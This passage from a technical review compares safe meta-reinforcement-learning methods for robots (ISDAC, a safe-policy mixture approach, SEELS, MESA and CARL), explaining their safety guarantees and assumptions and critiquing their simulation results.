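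A stricter rule requires the controller to stay safe in every state it visits. Random disturbances usually make certainty impossible, so the designer chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, distinguish two versions of this rule:

- At each step separately: P(safe at step t) ≥ 1 − δ, for every t
- Over the whole run: P(safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

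Suppose δ is 1% and the run has 100 steps. If the risks at different steps are independent, the per-step rule allows a 63% chance of at least one violation, while the whole-run rule allows 1%. When the robot is wrong about a crate's weight, it is wrong at every step, so the risks aren't independent. The chance of a violation under the per-step rule could then be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

### Safety that depends on the controller's belief

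ISDAC aims to satisfy the limit in every state. Its main idea is that safety depends on the controller's belief about the task as well as on its physical state. Suppose a wheeled robot could be on either a dry floor or an icy one. Driving fast is always safe on a dry floor but leads to a crash half the time on ice. If the controller assigns a 95% probability to the floor being dry, driving fast has a 97.5% chance of being safe. At 50%, the chance is 75%, even though the robot's position and speed are the same.

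Li and colleagues define a safety value Q(x, b, u), which is the probability of never breaking the limit after taking action u in physical state x with belief b. It is 0 if the current state is already unsafe. Otherwise

Q(x, b, u) = E[ V(x′, b′) ]

where x′ and b′ are the next state and belief, and V is the probability of staying safe from then on. Since the calculation includes the next belief, it gives credit to actions that reveal the task safely. A few slow steps could show the robot that the floor is dry, after which driving fast would be acceptable.

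The exact value is hard to learn, so ISDAC uses a discounted version, which equals the probability of staying safe until the episode ends if it has a fixed chance of ending after each step. The discounted value depends on the chance chosen. A robot with a 0.1% risk of violation at every step will certainly break the limit eventually, but if episodes have a 1% chance of ending after each step, its discounted safety value is about 91%.

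In meta-testing, ISDAC repeats these steps:

1. An encoder like PEARL's turns the experience so far into a Gaussian distribution over a task variable, and the program draws one value from it.
2. The task policy, which training has adjusted for high reward, proposes an action.
3. The safety critic, a trained network, estimates the discounted safety value of taking that action and then following a backup policy.
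4. If the estimate is below a threshold close to 1, the robot takes the backup policy's action instead.
5. The program adds the result to its experience.

The backup policy is trained only to maximise the safety value. Training also penalises the task policy for proposing actions with a low safety value, so the backup policy shouldn't have to intervene constantly.

In theory, the safety value depends on the whole belief, but in the working algorithm the critic receives a single value drawn from the encoder's distribution, which doesn't show how wide that distribution is. If the encoder can't distinguish a dry floor from an icy one, the critic may evaluate one action as if the floor were dry and the next as if it were icy.

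### Obeying a speed limit

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared it with PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty to keep the expected cost below a limit.

In one test, the robot had to run forwards or backwards, with more reward for higher speed and a speed limit of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. There were 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, each with its own target, which the robot had to infer from the reward.

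| Method | Return | Timesteps over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | High | Many |
| PEARL-Lagrangian | Not singled out | Fewer, but well above zero |
| ISDAC | Competitive | Almost none |

PEARL did what its objective rewards. If the target is 3, a robot that obeys the limit misses the target by at least 1.5 at every step. Obeying the limit lowers even an ideal controller's reward by an average of 0.375 per step over targets spread evenly from 0 to 3. Comparing these controllers by return alone would therefore tend to favour the one that breaks the limit. For targets below 1.5, where reward and safety don't conflict, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL.

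However, these tests provide little evidence about ISDAC's main idea, because the tasks differ only in their reward. The robot's body and the speed limit stay the same, so which actions are safe doesn't depend on the task, and a safety critic with no information about the task could in principle have done just as well. A better test would vary something like friction or body mass, so that the same action is safe in one task and unsafe in another.

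Li and colleagues tested each method only in simulation, with just three random seeds. They left out three earlier safe meta-learning methods because they couldn't get satisfactory results from them with the same amount of interaction. The comparison therefore shows that ISDAC is safer than two versions of PEARL, but not that it is better than other methods designed for safety.

### Starting with a policy that is safe on every task

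Ni and Kamgarpour start with a policy that is already safe, so they don't have to rely on a learned critic. Their method trains in simulation, where violations do no harm. It samples many tasks, discards near-duplicates and learns a near-optimal policy for each of the rest. It also learns a single policy that meets the safety limit on all of them, though usually with a low reward.

On a new task, it works as follows:

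1. Select the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward.
2. Run the safe policy for many episodes, and compare the average reward and cost with the values predicted for the candidate's task.
3. If they differ too much, discard the candidate and select the next one.
4. If they agree, use the candidate in a small share of episodes and the safe policy in the rest.
5. Keep comparing, and increase the candidate's share as the evidence grows.

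The candidate policy's initial share is small enough that even the worst possible candidate couldn't push the average below the safety limit. For their proofs, Ni and Kamgarpour score the safety of each step from −1 to 1 and require the discounted total to be at least 0. With γ = 0.9, the total lies between −10 and 10. If the safe policy's total is 1 and the errors from training are negligible, the formula gives the candidate an initial share of 1/21, or about 5%. If the candidate's total were −10, the average would still be 0.48.

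Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the robot uses meets the limit and the robot approaches the best safe policy for its task. The number of episodes it needs depends on how many meaningfully different tasks there are, not on the number of states and actions. They also prove that, for some task distributions, no algorithm could do much better.

The limit here is on the expected cost. At the start of each episode, the robot chooses either the safe policy or the candidate and follows it until the end. In the example, about one episode in 20 would therefore use the candidate alone, with nothing to stop it from behaving unsafely. This could be acceptable if the cost is wear on a motor, but not if it is a collision with a person.

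The rule could also require more evidence than a real robot can collect. With the same plan for 100,000 episodes and the same 5% chance of error, it requires about 51,000 episodes with the safe policy before the candidate gets its first share. A wider safety margin speeds up learning considerably. If the safe policy scored 5 instead of 1, about 2,000 episodes would be enough.

### The gridworld test

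Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent sometimes moves in a random direction. The tasks differ only in how often this happens. When random moves are rare, the best route to the goal runs between two unsafe areas, but when they are common, the agent does better to go the long way around the edge.

They computed the safe policy for the highest noise level, 0.5, so it was also safe at every lower level. They then drew ten test tasks with noise levels mostly near 0.3. Their method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of three alternatives. One of the three was among the safe meta-learning methods missing from the ISDAC comparison. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within the limit, so the experiment shows faster learning, not greater safety.

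The guarantee assumes that one policy is safe on every task by a fixed margin. This assumption was easy to meet on the grid, where more noise always means more danger. A robot arm might meet it by standing still. But a car in traffic or a drone in wind can't simply stop, and a force that holds up a heavy payload could throw a light one. If no single policy is safe for both payloads, the method has no safe policy to start from.

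### Planning for every payload that fits the evidence

Lew and colleagues need only a small region in which the robot can stay safe, rather than a policy that is safe everywhere. Their method, SEELS, explores from that region until it knows enough to reach the goal. It models the robot's motion as

next state = known physics + θᵀφ(state, action) + noise

Here φ is a neural network that meta-training fits to data from many systems, such as robots with different payloads. Its weights then stay fixed, and the robot learns only the parameters θ, using an exact Bayesian update. The steps are:

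1. Start in a region where a simple existing controller can keep the robot safe with any payload.
2. Calculate a confidence set, which contains all the values of θ that are still plausible.
3. Look for a plan that reaches the goal without breaking a limit for any θ in the set. If there is one, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, choose a movement that should provide a lot of information, is safe for every θ in the set and ends back in the starting region.
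5. Update θ with the new data and return to step 2.

The confidence sets contain the true θ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the guarantee covers the whole run, however long exploration takes. If an obstacle blocks the only route to the goal, the robot keeps exploring safely near its starting point.

Besides the safe starting region, the guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true motion and that the prior over θ is calibrated or too broad. For a system with six state variables and δ = 10%, the prior's 99.2% region for each variable has to contain the true parameters at least 99.2% of the time. Designers can check this on held-out systems, but by the zero-failure formula they would need to test about 360 without a miss to establish it with 95% confidence.

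Lew and colleagues simulated a free-flying robot that moves cargo on a space station. The combined mass of the robot and cargo ranged from 25 to 60 kg, and the cargo could shift the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. They ran 250 problems with various cargoes and obstacles. The robot succeeded only if it avoided obstacles, stayed within limits such as maximum speed, and reached the goal. The table gives the results with low noise and δ = 10%.

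| Method | Avoids obstacles | Reaches the goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS | 97.6% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Calibrated prior, but generic features instead of a meta-learned network | 84.0% | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| Ignores uncertainty about the payload | 39.6% | 22.8% | 19.6% |

The robot that ignored its uncertainty about the payload headed straight for the goal and hit an obstacle in about 60% of problems. With SEELS, the robot first made an average of two or three exploratory movements. The middle row shows that a calibrated prior isn't enough if the model can't represent how the robot moves.

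With more noise, SEELS succeeded in 90.0% of problems, which is consistent with the guarantee but leaves no margin. The program checks only a sample of the possible trajectories for each plan, so it can miss a dangerous one. This may explain why, with low noise, the success rate stayed near 93% even when Lew and colleagues raised the acceptable failure rate to 50%. They suspect that this sampling caused most of the remaining failures.

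The safe starting region can also be hard to guarantee. Lew and colleagues tested a simulated arm whose links weighed 1.85 kg each, and they note that a lighter arm would have left the region within one second. The training range went down to 1.75 kg, so some arms in that range may also have left the region.

### Learning about risk from recorded violations

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses meta-learning to predict risk. It applies MAML to a safety critic so that the critic can adapt quickly to a robot with different dynamics, such as one with a weak motor. The critic is first trained on recordings from other environments, which include many safety violations. It then takes several gradient steps on a dataset from the new environment, 10 to 100 times smaller than the training datasets. The robot then starts learning its task, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the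 predicted risk is too high.

Because the recordings contain so many violations, the critic initially overestimates the risk. The overestimate shrinks as the robot gathers experience, which is appropriate because the robot should be most cautious at the start. Luo and colleagues report up to half as many violations in new environments across five simulated problems, with no loss of task performance.

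But someone has to collect the small dataset from the new environment before this protection begins. Accident logs could provide it for a type of robot already in use. For a new robot or site, the first violations might have to happen while people collect the data. MESA also assumes that the same states are unsafe in every environment and that only the dynamics differ, so it doesn't cover a task with a new kind of hazard.

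### When the task is outside the training distribution

None of these four methods guarantees safety on a task outside its training distribution. Li and colleagues, for instance, drew test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. On an unfamiliar task, ISDAC's safety critic and backup policy would both rely on the same wrong estimate of the task, so the same error could make a dangerous action look safe and make the backup action dangerous too.

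Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the distribution to future work. On their grid, a noise level of 0.7 could make even the safe policy break the limit from the first episode. The method might eventually discard every candidate because the costs don't match any of its predictions, but it has no safer policy to switch to.

In SEELS, a payload slightly heavier than any in training might still be manageable, because new data can move the estimate of θ towards the right value. The first movements would be the riskiest, since they depend almost entirely on the prior. A crate of sloshing liquid would be worse if the network can't represent its motion. The confidence set would keep shrinking around a wrong answer despite the bad fit, as in the earlier example of the lines through the origin, and the robot would eventually head for the goal.

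MESA's small dataset gives it some information about an unfamiliar environment, but Luo and colleagues also assume that the new environment comes from the training distribution.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, deliberately tested their method, CARL, outside its training range. CARL trains several models of how the robot moves on a variety of simulated environments, along with a predictor of catastrophes such as collisions. In a new environment, it chooses the sequence of actions with the highest value of

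predicted reward − λ × predicted risk of catastrophe

where λ sets the degree of caution. It then fine-tunes the models on the results. CARL isn't strictly meta-learned, because its training doesn't include practice at adapting, and it offers no guarantee.

A second version of CARL has no catastrophe predictor and ranks plans by the worst half of their predicted rewards. It focuses on the worst possible outcomes of each plan, much as RoML focuses on the worst tasks. It did much worse than the main version at controlling a running cheetah with a disabled joint, and it dropped balls more often when rotating them with a robot hand. Low reward was therefore a poor substitute for direct information about danger.

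In a driving test, a car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. The cars used in training were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide. With wider cars, the main version of CARL generally had fewer collisions than the alternatives. At a width of 0.2, twice the training maximum, it was the only method that completed the turn, while the others hit the edge in nearly every attempt. It drove more slowly and took a wider path.

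The results were much less encouraging for a cart that had to balance a pole. The training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 units long. With poles of 1.5 units or longer, nearly every method, including CARL, had a catastrophe in all ten adaptation episodes, though CARL lasted longer before failing. A meta-learned controller based on MAML failed in nearly every episode even with a pole length from the training range, despite having 1,500 times as many training episodes as CARL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MAML controller may need many more episodes to adapt.

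The difference between the car and the pole probably arises because caution helps more with the car. A slow, wide turn is safer for a car of any width, so the robot can benefit from it without knowing the exact width. To balance a pole, the cart has to make movements that suit the pole's length, and it can't slow the fall while it learns them.
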